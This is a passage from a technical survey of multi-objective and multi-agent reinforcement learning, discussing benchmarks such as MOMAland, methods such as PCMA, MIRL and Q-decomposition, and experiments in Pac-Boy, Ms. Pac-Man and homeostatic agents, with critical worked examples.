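Non-linear utility functions cause problems even with plain sums. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robots values their work at the number of floors washed times the number of windows washed. Specialising is then worth 6 × 6 = 36, and splitting the time evenly is worth 4 × 4 = 16. But if robot A applied this function to its own work alone, it would split its time, because that would be worth 3 × 1 = 3 and washing only floors would be worth 0. Most of the methods described below avoid this problem by using weighted sums.

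### The MOMAland benchmark

Before 2024, researchers had no widely used set of test tasks with both several agents and several objectives, which made results hard to compare. Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) released *MOMALAND*, an open library of 13 such environments. The table gives some examples.

| Rewards | Task | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Drones surround a target that stays still, moves or flees | Stay close to the target, stay away from one another |
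| Team | Walking robots carry a package together | Move quickly, keep the package steady |
| Team or individual | Tourists choose a section of a beach | Avoid empty or crowded sections, mix two types of visitor |
| Individual | Drivers choose routes through a road network | Travel time, cost |
| Individual, with opponents | Connect 4 | Win, win quickly, hold more tokens in each column |

When a method produces a set of policies for an unknown utility function, Felten and colleagues score the set in three ways. The simplest score is the number of policies that no other policy in the set dominates. The hypervolume is the size of the region between the policies' value vectors and a fixed, poor reference point. The expected utility assumes linear preferences. It takes the best policy in the set for each possible choice of weights, then averages the resulting utilities:

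$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}} \; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big]$$

Hypervolume and expected utility can value the same vector very differently. In the earlier coverage-set example, the vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With (0, 0) as the reference point, the hypervolume is 16 and comes entirely from (4, 4), because the other two vectors span no area. If all weights are equally likely, the expected utility is 7.5, and (4, 4) contributes nothing. Removing (10, 0) leaves the hypervolume at 16 but lowers the expected utility to 5.8. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With (−10, −10), it is 316, and only 16 of that depends on (4, 4).

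Felten and colleagues' baselines mostly reuse existing methods. One baseline trains the team with MAPPO on a fixed set of weights and repeats this for 20 evenly spaced sets. On the package-carrying task, all three scores improved during training, but the run with the largest hypervolume found only four non-dominated policies. A policy that is best for some set of positive weights cannot be dominated, so most of the 20 policies either fell short of the best one for their weights or reached nearly the same trade-off as another.

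Another baseline merges the team into one agent. Two existing single-agent methods then reliably learned to collect items of three colours on an eight-by-eight grid. The team had only two members with five actions each, or 25 joint actions, so the test provides little evidence about larger teams.

Agents that learned independently struggled in the beach problem. In the smaller version, 50 tourists choose among five sections, each with a capacity of three. A section with x visitors scores x·e^(−x/3) for crowding, which is highest at three visitors. If ten tourists go to each section, the total is about 1.8. If 38 crowd onto one section and each of the others has three, the total is about 4.4. The best outcome for the group therefore requires most tourists to stay on one overcrowded section. The agents did better with the team reward than with individual rewards, but they scored higher during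 early exploration than later. Felten and colleagues conclude that such tasks need some additional way to coordinate.

In the driving task, each driver had its own reward, and adding a second objective helped the group. When 4,200 simulated drivers cared only about time, they all took the same tempting route and averaged 18 units of travel time, although 15 was possible. The second objective was to minimize cost, a toll for delaying others like the charge described earlier. When drivers gave cost a weight of at least 0.5, the average travel time fell to 15.

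Felten and colleagues report no baseline results for the competitive board games. They also call the case of individual rewards and unknown utility functions an important open problem, with very few methods available. A later benchmark, MOSMAC (2025), adds longer tasks in which a team must pursue several objectives in sequence.

### Different weights as different roles

Suppose two self-driving cars approach a junction without traffic lights. If both give most weight to speed, they may crash, and if both give most weight to safety, both will wait. They do better if one emphasises speed and the other safety. Wang and colleagues use this example to motivate PCMA, a method they published in June 2026, in which each team member learns its own weighting of the objectives.

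PCMA does not use a strictly shared reward vector. All agents receive the same team reward, such as a point for winning a battle, but this reward is often rare. Each agent therefore also receives its own vector of guiding rewards, such as damage dealt and health lost. If J_team is the average team return, **J**ᵢ is agent i's average guiding return and **p**ᵢ contains its weights, the agent's utility is

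$$U_i = J_{\text{team}} + \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{J}_i$$

Training works as follows:

1. At each step, a planner network draws a set of weights for each agent, based on what that agent observes.
2. The agent's policy chooses an action from the observation and the weights.
3. The learning program improves the policies using the team reward and a fraction of the weighted guiding rewards.
4. It improves the planner using the team reward alone, plus a small bonus for weights that differ between agents.

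Wang and colleagues support the bonus with a result about small learning steps. For N agents and a step of size η, the team return rises by at least

$$\eta\Big(\sum_i \big\|\nabla_i J_{\text{team}}\big\|^2 + N\,\bar{\mathbf{p}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{b}} + N\kappa D_p\Big)$$

apart from an error that becomes negligible as η shrinks. The first term is the gain from following the team reward directly. In the second, **p̄** contains the average weights and **b̄** measures how much each guiding objective helps the team on average. D_p measures how much the agents' weights differ. The constant κ is positive only by assumption: if an agent's weights differ from the average, they must lean towards the objectives through which that agent is especially useful to the team.

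The result depends mostly on this assumption, as Wang and colleagues' own example shows. Two agents each choose a number, and the team does best with ½ and −½. One guiding objective pulls each agent towards 1, and the other pulls each towards −1. With the best shared weights, the agents settle at ¼ and −¼. If the first agent puts three quarters of its weight on the pull towards 1 and the second puts three quarters on the pull towards −1, they reach the best outcome. If they swap weights, both stay at 0, which is worse than with shared weights.

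In this example, the team reward alone would also have led the agents to ½ and −½. The different weights only remove a distortion that the guiding rewards introduced. Guiding rewards are useful when the team reward is too rare to learn from, but here the team reward is available at every choice.

Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three existing methods on eight tasks, with three runs each. All the baselines weighted the guiding objectives equally. Six of the tasks have a success rate:

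| Task | PCMA | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | 100% | 80% |
| Four predators catch two prey | 96% | 91% |
| Four drones catch a target | 94% | 87% |
| StarCraft, three marines | 97% | 97% |
| StarCraft, five mixed units | 100% | 97% |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 87% | 80% |

The clearest gain is on the landmark task, but the setup of that comparison favours PCMA. The two guiding objectives are closeness to landmark 1 and closeness to landmark 2. With equal weights, every point on the straight line between the landmarks is equally good, so the guiding rewards never direct a baseline agent to either one. In PCMA, one agent learned to favour landmark 1 and the other landmark 2, so their "preferences" amount to a division of labour. On most of the other tasks, the advantage is small or the results vary a lot between runs. In the package-carrying task, for example,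 PCMA moved the package 94 units on average (standard deviation 31), and the best baseline moved it 75 (standard deviation 21).

On the landmark task, Wang and colleagues also tried random weights and a single set of weights for the whole team. They conclude that the planner learns useful roles and doesn't just add variety. Learning slowed when the bonus for differences was too large.

A simulation of up to ten cars at a junction had no planner. The designers gave cars from the north and east a weight of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and gave the other cars the reverse. A learned adjustment then changed these weights. In the cooperative setting, 69.6% of cars completed their route, compared with 68.6% for the best baseline. In the setting that Wang and colleagues call competitive, collisions fell from 32% to 23%, but successful trips per hour also fell, from 1,674 to 1,192.

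The cars in the competitive setting had the same learned rewards and starting weights as in the cooperative one. The main difference for PCMA was an extra training term that kept the two groups' weights apart, so neither group represented passengers with interests of their own. If the weights belonged to passengers, a method that changed them to help the team would override what the passengers wanted.

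### Credit for each objective

Xia and Herrmann (October 2026) distinguish two kinds of weights. The owner sets the team weights, which alone determine how good a joint policy is. Each agent also has internal weights, which affect only how it learns and, in one version, how it acts.

Their method, MIRL, first estimates what each agent contributed to each objective. A central critic **Q** predicts the team's value vector for a joint action. The program then subtracts the average prediction over the actions that agent i might have taken, while everyone else's actions stay the same:

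$$\mathbf{A}_i = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i'}\big[\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}))\big]$$

Suppose cleaning robot B washes windows for the whole shift while A chooses between floors and windows with equal probability. The team gets (6, 6) if A chooses floors and (0, 8) if it chooses windows, an average of (3, 7). A's credit for choosing floors is (6, 6) minus this average, or (3, −1). With weights of 0.5 each, this credit is worth 1, so A becomes more likely to choose floors. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is worth −0.2, so A becomes less likely to choose floors.

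To learn the internal weights, MIRL first uses them to update the agents' policies, then collects new episodes with the updated policies and scores these episodes by the owner's weights. It then shifts the internal weights in the direction that would have raised this score. In the static version, MIRL-S, each agent has a single set of weights. In the dynamic version, MIRL-D, a network computes new weights at every step from what the agent has observed so far.

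Xia and Herrmann tested the method on four simulated tasks in which two or three agents move to target positions while saving energy. One task, Reference, also requires the agents to tell each other where to go. Each method ran three times on each task, for five million steps per run. The table gives the hypervolume, with standard deviations for the two closest methods. MO-COMA uses the same credit calculation as MIRL, but without internal weights.

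| Task | Independent learners | MO-MIX | Best MAPPO-style baseline | MO-COMA | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,223 | 1,213 | 1,512 | 1,570 ± 9 | 1,595 ± 20 |
| Formation | 1,360 | 1,526 | 1,975 | 2,179 ± 23 | 2,196 ± 16 |
| Line | 1,245 | 1,239 | 1,697 | 1,959 ± 26 | 1,966 ± 24 |
| Reference | 1,844 | 2,016 | 2,413 | 2,567 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 |

MIRL-D has the highest average on every task, but the internal weights add only 0.4% to 1.6% to MO-COMA's hypervolume. With three runs per task, gains of this size could easily be due to chance. MO-COMA itself beats the best MAPPO-style baseline by 4% to 15%, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving credit separately for each objective. Some may come from MO-COMA's recurrent policy network, which can retain information from earlier observations.

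MO-MIX did little better than independent learners, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. MO-MIX had to choose from a short list of directions, although the tasks allow continuous movement. It also trained a single network for all trade-offs, while the other methods trained a separate policy for each of 21 sets of team weights.

Internal weights probably bring only modest gains, because they do not change the best joint policy for the owner and can only help the agents find it. They may be more useful when the search is harder. Xia and Herrmann tested only two objectives and very small teams, and say their tasks do not let them link particular weights to particular roles.

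### Team members with different utility functions

Both of these methods give agents different weights to help the team. Li and colleagues instead try to cover agents that have their own utility functions. They train each agent to raise its own weighted reward and judge the group by the average utility of its members. Their motivating example is that a traveller in a hurry cares more about arriving on time, while one who books early cares more about the price.

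Their central critic receives every agent's observation, action and weights. To estimate how the agents affect one another's rewards, it uses attention, which lets a network learn how strongly each input should influence each output. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. Li and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, including four from MOMAland, with ten runs per task. Their method had the highest average utility on all nine tasks and the largest hypervolume on six. Agents that learned without access to the others' weights did worse on every task than agents that received them, so this information seems to help learning.

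Li and colleagues also claim to prove that an agent needs to observe or model the others' weights for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium to make sense. In such an equilibrium, each player has private information and plays the strategy that is best on average, given what it believes about the others. According to their theorem, the concept doesn't apply if an agent knows only that the others' weights are uniformly random. This looks wrong, because Bayesian games were designed for this kind of uncertainty. For example, in a textbook auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, two bidders each know their own value for the item and know only that the other's value is uniformly random between 0 and 1. This auction has an equilibrium in which each bids half its value.

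The experiments are also a limited test of conflicting interests. The weights came from the experimenters rather than users, through a fixed linear rule that turned each agent's observations into weights. With such a rule, an agent's reward vector and observation determine a single number at every step, so in principle the task is an ordinary game with one reward per agent. Training directly on that number worked worse, which suggests that vectors can make learning easier even when the game can be defined without them.

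Average utility is also hard to interpret when the agents are opponents. In one of the nine tasks, predators chase a prey. A catch raises the predators' reward and lowers the prey's, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. Energy savings on either side always raise the average. A high average therefore doesn't show that either side is playing well.

Li and colleagues describe their agents as approaching an equilibrium, but they did not test whether any agent could do better by changing only its own policy. One could test this by freezing the other agents, retraining one agent for its own weights and measuring how much it gains. Lin and colleagues measured such gains for their agents.

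## One agent that adds up the values of its sub-agents

Two cleaning robots can wash floors and windows at the same time, but a single robot with a sub-agent for each task has to choose between them. In Q-decomposition, as Russell and Zimdars call their method, the arbitrator chooses by the sum of the sub-agents' values Qᵢ:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_a Q_\Sigma(s,a)$$

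VDN, the team method from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), also adds up values, but it has to learn them from a single team reward.

Suppose Yusuf has to travel without Xenia. A cost sub-agent, whose reward includes Yusuf's weight of 0.9, reports −4.5 for the train and −18 for the taxi. A time sub-agent, whose reward includes his weight of 0.1, reports −3 and −1. The sums are −7.5 and −19, so Yusuf takes the train. If the sub-agents only recommended actions, the arbitrator would have one vote for each option and no information showing that the choice matters far more for cost than for time.

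### Who controls the next action

Yusuf's trip is a single choice. In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and no sub-agent decides that alone. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, sub-agent i receives the reward rᵢ, and the agent then takes action a′ in the next state s′. Under the Sarsa rule (short for state, action, reward, state, action), the sub-agent learns from the action that the whole agent takes next:

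$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Under local Q-learning, the sub-agent instead uses whichever next action is best for its own reward:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b) - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

Q-learning, a standard method for an agent with one reward, assumes that the agent will take its own best action next. This assumption is wrong for a sub-agent whenever the arbitrator chooses a different action. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use Russell and Zimdars's name for this mistake, the illusion of control.

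To see why the Sarsa rule avoids it, add up the updates of all the sub-agents. If the total reward r is the sum of their rewards, the result is

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \leftarrow Q_\Sigma(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q_\Sigma(s',a') - Q_\Sigma(s,a)\big]$$

This is exactly the Sarsa rule for one learner that receives the total reward. If all the sub-agents evaluate the same policy, their converged values also sum to that policy's true total value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives a short proof that also allows a fixed weight on each reward.

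The arbitrator can therefore improve the policy by taking the action with the highest sum. The sub-agents then evaluate the improved policy, and the cycle repeats until no change of action improves it further. The agent reaches the best overall policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces its random exploration.

Adding up the local Q-learning updates gives a different result. Each sub-agent picks its own best next action, so the sum of the maxima takes the place of the maximum of the sum:

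$$\sum_i \max_{b} Q_i(s',b) \;\ge\; \max_{b} \sum_i Q_i(s',b)$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every sub-agent. Otherwise, the left side is higher, and the agent overestimates what it can get from that state.

Q-learning can still work if every sub-agent learns from the next action with the highest total value, whether or not the agent takes it. The sum of the sub-agents' values then follows ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) use this method in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* and prove that the sum converges to the true optimal values.

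### An agent that never moves

An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every action. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where it differs between actions. An agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or stay where it is. Each goal has its own sub-agent, and reaching either goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Let the discount factor be 0.9.

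With local Q-learning, each sub-agent values staying at 0.9, because its estimate assumes that the agent will go to that sub-agent's goal on the next step. Staying therefore scores 1.8 in total, while going to a goal scores only 1, because the other sub-agent gives it 0. The agent stays, and since it faces the same choice with the same values at every step, it never moves. Each 0.9 would be correct if that sub-agent controlled the next action, but the agent can reach only one of the goals.

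The agent goes straight to a goal if the sub-agents evaluate the policy that it follows. If that policy is to stay forever, staying is worth 0 and going to a goal is worth 1, so the arbitrator switches to, say, goal 1. Under this new policy, waiting one step first is worth 0.9 to the first sub-agent and 0 to the second. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 for going immediately, so the agent does not wait.

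Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot decide whether to eat or drink. The agent can get stuck even when one goal is worth more than the other, so choosing at random between equally good actions wouldn't help. If the goals are worth 3 and 1, staying scores 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and going to the better goal scores 3, so the agent stays.

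The same thing can happen when the agent could collect everything. Suppose it stands against a wall to the south, with fruits two steps away to the north, east and west, each worth 1. A fruit two steps away has a value of γ, because its reward comes on the second step. Walking into the wall leaves the agent in place and delays all three fruits by one step, so it scores 3γ². A step north scores γ for the northern fruit, but it puts the other two fruits three steps away, where each contributes only γ³. The agent prefers the wall if

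$$3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad (2\gamma-1)(1-\gamma) > 0$$

This is true for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, the scores are 2.43 for the wall and 2.36 for a step towards a fruit. The correct values are 1.69 and 1.88, because after the first fruit the agent has to walk four steps to reach each of the others.

Some tasks have no attractors. In scheduling, working on one job may delay another but doesn't undo the work already done on it. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if no action is ever worse for a sub-agent than losing one turn. Navigation tasks don't meet this condition, since a step towards one fruit can be a step away from another. In these tasks, a discount factor of at most 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of actions, still rules out attractors if the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With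 four directions, the limit is one third. The agent then keeps making progress, but it may still take a poor route.

### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning

Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions a sub-agent can make about the agent's future actions. The table applies each to the two-goal example, in which going to a goal always scores 1.

| Planning | Assumed next action | Score for staying |
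|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The best one for the sub-agent's own reward | 1.8 |
| Agnostic | A random one | 0.86 |
| Empathic | The one the arbitrator would choose | 0.9 |

Egocentric planning is local Q-learning. Agnostic planning has no attractors, because all the sub-agents evaluate the same random policy and their values add up correctly. Acting on these values is never worse than acting at random, but it can be far from optimal near danger. Suppose an agent on a narrow bridge can step forward for a reward of 10, or step left or right and fall for a reward of −10. Random steps would give it −3.3 on average, so it won't walk onto the bridge if it can get 0 elsewhere, even though once there it would step forward and collect the 10.

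Empathic planning is close to the Sarsa rule, except that it uses the arbitrator's best action and ignores exploratory ones. Laroche and colleagues prove that it leads to the best overall policy if every sub-agent sees the full state. Under that condition, however, having sub-agents offers no obvious advantage, because their values add up to the same value function that an undivided agent would learn, and each sub-agent faces a state space just as large.

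### What the split saves

The main benefit is that each sub-agent can ignore most of the state. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to collect fruits on a ten-by-ten grid as quickly as possible. The robot and five fruits can have 10¹² combinations of positions. If each fruit has its own sub-agent that sees only the robot and that fruit, five tables of 10⁴ entries are enough, and all five sub-agents can learn from the same experience.

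The separate, egocentric values may also be easier to learn because each depends only on the distance to one fruit. The exact values require finding the shortest route through all the fruits, a version of the travelling salesman problem, for which no fast exact method is known. Laroche and colleagues gave neural networks the correct values for 1,000 states of a five-by-five grid, so the networks had to represent the values but not discover them. In theory, the exact values lead to much better routes than the egocentric ones. But the networks had the most trouble learning the exact values, and they learned the egocentric ones fastest when each fruit had a separate output. When the discount factor was close to 1, attractors largely removed this advantage.

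Van Seijen and colleagues also tried dividing a task without adding up the sub-agents' values. In the game Catch, a paddle has to catch a falling ball. One sub-agent saw the whole screen and suggested a direction every two steps. The other moved the paddle, saw only the area around it, and received a small extra reward for following the suggestion. On the largest screen, this pair had learned the game after 200 rounds of training, while an ordinary agent had learned almost nothing after 800. The size of the extra reward was critical. On a smaller screen, the second sub-agent missed distant balls without the extra reward. It followed every suggestion and overshot when the reward was 2, but caught almost every ball when the reward was 0.1.

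Separate values can also help to explain an action, as in the example of the smashed vase. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains a robot with one map of values for each part of its reward, and all the maps learn from the same overall next action. Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that such values have meaning only as a sum. This seems too strong once the policy has stopped changing, because each value is then the return the agent can expect from that part of its reward. The warning does apply earlier in training, and even more to egocentric values. For example, the stationary agent's two values of 0.9 are for goals that it will never reach.

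A sub-agent that sees only one fruit can't predict where the other fruits will lead the agent. Empathic planning must then rely on a guess about the arbitrator's choice, and its guarantee no longer holds. Egocentric and agnostic sub-agents still converge to fixed values if what each one sees is enough to predict what it will see next, but those values can lead to a poor policy.

### Pac-Boy

Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, tests these trade-offs. The player moves in four directions through an 11-by-11 maze with 76 open positions. Every position except the start contains a fruit with probability one half. The player earns 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching one of the two randomly moving ghosts. A game ends after 300 steps or when the player has eaten all the fruits. The player, fruits and ghosts can be arranged in about 10²⁸ ways.

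Each possible fruit location has a sub-agent that sees only the player's position, so its table covers 76 states. Each ghost has a sub-agent that sees the positions of the player and that ghost, so its table covers 5,776 states. Games start with an average of 37.5 fruits, so about 40 sub-agents contribute to the first decision.

In the first experiment, van Seijen and colleagues used local Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.4. The agent came very close to the highest possible score and clearly beat a linear learner that had the same inputs. It also clearly beat two deep Q-networks, neural networks that learned action values from an image of the maze.

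Laroche and colleagues then tested how much of this success was due to the low discount factor. They trained six methods for 50 epochs of 20,000 steps and played 80 test games after each epoch. The highest possible average score is 37.5, and random play scores about −80.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Egocentric, γ = 0.4 | Near-optimal, and usually finished about 20 steps sooner than empathic |
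| Empathic, γ = 0.9 | Near-optimal after 10 epochs |
| Agnostic, γ = 0.9 | Better than the deep Q-network, but rarely ate all the fruits |
| Deep Q-network | Far from optimal, and sometimes ran into ghosts |
| Egocentric, γ = 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning |
| Linear Q-learning | Slightly worse than egocentric with γ = 0.9 |

With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the centre of the maze, stayed there until a ghost came near, and then dodged it perfectly. The agnostic player was too cautious because its values included the chance of walking into a ghost at random. Even distant ghosts could outweigh the last few fruits. The empathic player also had some trouble finishing.

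A discount factor of 0.4 works in this maze because it makes the player head for the nearest fruits, which happens to be nearly optimal. It also gives distant fruits almost no value. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.39 at a discount factor of 0.9. Laroche and colleagues therefore added random noise to every sub-agent's reward. With this noise, empathic planning did better than egocentric planning, even when the noise variance was 100 times larger for empathic planning.

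These results favour empathic planning, but the theorem doesn't explain them, since none of the sub-agents saw the full state. Laroche and colleagues report that learning always converged in their experiments, which is encouraging, but Pac-Boy is a small game in which most rewards are independent of one another.

### Ms. Pac-Man

Later in 2017, the same group's *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to the original game. It gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own value function and used agnostic planning. To save time, the agent first learned how to reach each location in the game's four mazes, which took close to 1,800 small value functions. It then multiplied the values for an object's current location by the number of points the object was worth.

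The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start and 23,770 from random starts. The human scores used for comparison were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning methods had scored 6,673 and 2,251.

Part of this lead might have come from the input, because the program extracted the objects' positions from the screen. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore gave the same positions to A3C, a standard deep-learning method. Its score from the standard start rose only from 2,168 to 2,423, so better input can't explain much of the gap. But the researchers also told their agent which objects carried rewards, added a penalty for touching ghosts and built in special exploration rules, so the scores are evidence for the whole design and not for adding up values alone. When only a few pellets remained, the ghosts' negative values outweighed the pellets' positive ones, and the agent had trouble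 finishing levels until the researchers rescaled the values of the objects that earned points.

### Repairing a limited view

A later approach keeps the cheap sub-agents and learns to correct their sum. In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) first train the sub-agents separately and freeze their values. A neural network δ that sees the full state then learns from the total reward:

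$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(s_i,a) + \delta(s,a)$$

Here sᵢ is the part of the state that sub-agent i sees. In the two-goal example, the network would have to learn a correction of −0.9 for staying and 0 for going to a goal.

Bouton and colleagues tested this on a self-driving car that must avoid several pedestrians and on a fishery with several boats. One controller directs all the boats in the fishery, so the boats have no separate interests. But the controller can still overfish if it adds up value functions that each ignore the other boats. The corrected agents did better than both the sub-agents alone and a network that learned the whole task from scratch, and they learned faster than that network. The correction network still has to handle the full state, but it starts from a reasonable estimate.

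In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) train simulated robots to reach distant goals. During training, a planner supplies a series of intermediate goals, and the robot earns a reward the first time it reaches each one. Serris and colleagues use a single neural network instead of separate tables. It takes the full state and estimates the value of one intermediate goal at a time, and the program adds up the estimates. All the estimates evaluate the policy that heads for the final goal, and Serris and colleagues prove that this makes the sum exact.

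They compared this with a method that pushes the robot to act as if an intermediate goal were the final one, which resembles egocentric planning. That method worked well in mazes, but a one-legged robot using it jumped towards the goal and then couldn't recover its balance. The new method had the highest average success rate over five tasks, with 30 runs each, although a simpler bonus for progress did slightly better on the two tasks that involved hopping and walking. The new method needs more computation as the number of intermediate goals grows, and the experiments relied on a hand-built planner.

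### Totals that are not sums

Even when the sub-agents see the full state, their values add up to the right total only if their rewards add up to the total reward and they use the same discount factor. The rewards don't add up to the total if the utility is non-linear, such as the number of floors times the number of windows.

Rietz and colleagues address an important exception to the plain sum, where some objectives have strict priority over others. Suppose a robot has three possible actions, with values of 10, 9.5 and 4 for safety, and 1, 3 and 20 for speed. With a plain sum, the robot would choose the third action, which has the highest total (24) but is much less safe. Rietz and colleagues instead allow only actions whose safety value is within a chosen margin of the best. With a margin of 1, the first two actions remain, and the robot chooses the second because it is faster.

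They turn this rule back into a sum by replacing the safety value of each allowed action with 0 and that of each forbidden action with minus infinity. The speed sub-agent then learns to choose only among the allowed actions. In simulated robot control, their method followed the priorities, while the comparison methods traded one objective against another. It also works with continuous movements, and designers can reuse sub-agents trained for earlier tasks.

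Other tasks combine their parts by a minimum or a maximum. For example, if a vehicle must reach every target, its success depends only on the target where it does worst. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) proves that some of these tasks decompose exactly into simpler ones, and derives an algorithm for reaching several targets in any order. The proof requires the parts to satisfy a monotonicity condition, so it doesn't cover every non-linear utility.

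In most of this work, the designer decides how to split the reward. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method, by Grimm and Singh, that learns the split. It searches for a split in which the agent can obtain each part and a policy that pursues one part collects little of the others. Such parts are convenient for separate learning, but they may not match objectives that a user would recognise, such as cost and time.

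## How one agent settles conflicts between its sub-agents

In Pac-Boy, a fruit's sub-agent stops affecting the player's choices once the player eats the fruit, but an animal's needs keep coming back. If food and water are in different places, an animal that stays near the food gets thirsty, so it has to keep deciding which need to serve next. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates this problem with an agent that has to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping several internal variables near set levels.

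### Four needs and one body

The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. It has one internal variable for each resource, and these variables could represent quantities such as water or blood sugar. Each step adds whatever the new square contains and lowers every variable by 0.004. All four variables start at 0.5, and the target for each is 5. The agent sees its own variables and the three-by-three block of squares around it, and must learn within a single run of 30,000 steps.

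Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs. In one, a single network learns from a combined reward. In the other, each variable has its own network and its own reward, and the arbitrator adds the action values of the four networks. Each of these four networks receives the same input as the single network but is smaller, so each agent has about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total.

The rewards depend on how far each variable is from its set level. Call this distance dᵢ for variable i. The single network's reward is the amount by which a step reduces D, and the reward of network i is the amount by which it reduces Dᵢ:

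$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}, \qquad D_i = d_i^2$$

Both agents began by acting at random and then reduced their random actions to 1% of steps, over a period that the researchers varied from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better the longer it explored. The length of the period made almost no difference to the four networks, which matched or beat the best single network even when it lasted only one step.

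The four networks also brought their variables to a steady level sooner, while the single network overshot at first. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level neither agent had experienced before. The four networks kept the other three variables steady, but the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the conflict between needs replaces random exploration. If the agent is short of water, reducing the shortage from 4 to 3 earns the water network 16 − 9 = 7 points, while reducing it from 1 to 0 earns only 1. The water network's values therefore differ most between actions when the shortage is large, and those differences determine where the agent goes. The food network learns from the whole trip, including squares it would never have steered the agent to. After the agent drinks, food is the larger shortage,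 and the water network learns from the trip to the food.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, repeated the comparison in a variety of environments. Agents with one sub-agent per need again explored without added randomness. They coped with environments that changed over time and still kept their variables steady when the number of needs grew. Further analysis suggested that these agents did well because they had built-in exploration and because their networks, each dealing with one need, represented the problem more efficiently.

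### Other possible reasons for the advantage

In the 2022 experiments, the two agents had different aims as well as different designs. The four separate rewards add up to the reduction in the sum of the squared distances, which is not the single network's reward. Suppose one variable is 2 away from its set level and the other three are exactly right. The single network's D is then 4, compared with 2 if all four variables are 1 away. The sum of the Dᵢ is 4 in both situations. But the researchers scored the agents by the sum of the plain distances, which is 2 in the first situation and 4 in the second, so the single network was trained to favour the situation with the worse score.

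The formula matters even more once one variable is stuck at 20. That variable is 15 away from its set level, so D can't fall below 225. Correcting another variable that is 1 away now reduces D by only 0.002, when before the change it could reduce D by 1. Each separate network still gets its full point. Unless the researchers took the stuck variable out of the formula, the single network lost most of its reward signal then, so its poor recovery is weak evidence against having one network.

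The separate networks also used local Q-learning, which makes sub-agents overestimate their future rewards. This did not trap the agent, and a likely reason is the low discount factor of 0.5. With a constant reward per step, all later rewards together count as much as the current one at a discount factor of 0.5 and nine times as much at 0.9, so mistaken assumptions about the future do less harm at 0.5. In the earlier example of the agent between three fruits, walking into the wall looks best only if the discount factor is above 0.5.

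Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single network best, so the choice did not put that network at a disadvantage. However, they report no test of the summed networks at other values. Those networks could perform worse at a higher discount factor, as egocentric planning did in Pac-Boy, where it went from near-optimal to poor when the discount factor rose from 0.4 to 0.9.

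Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, criticise this way of adding values and name the homeostasis agent as an example. In their illustration, an agent goes left or right and then makes a second choice. The left path leads to the most of one juice and the right path to the most of another. If both juices count equally, left is worth 3.5 and right is worth 4.5. But the summed values are 5 for both, because each juice's learner computes its value as if the second choice will be the best one for that juice. An agent that relies on the sum can therefore only pick a side at random. The example has no discounting. The errors of 1.5 for left and 0.5 for right come entirely from the second step, so a discount factor of 0.5 would halve them.

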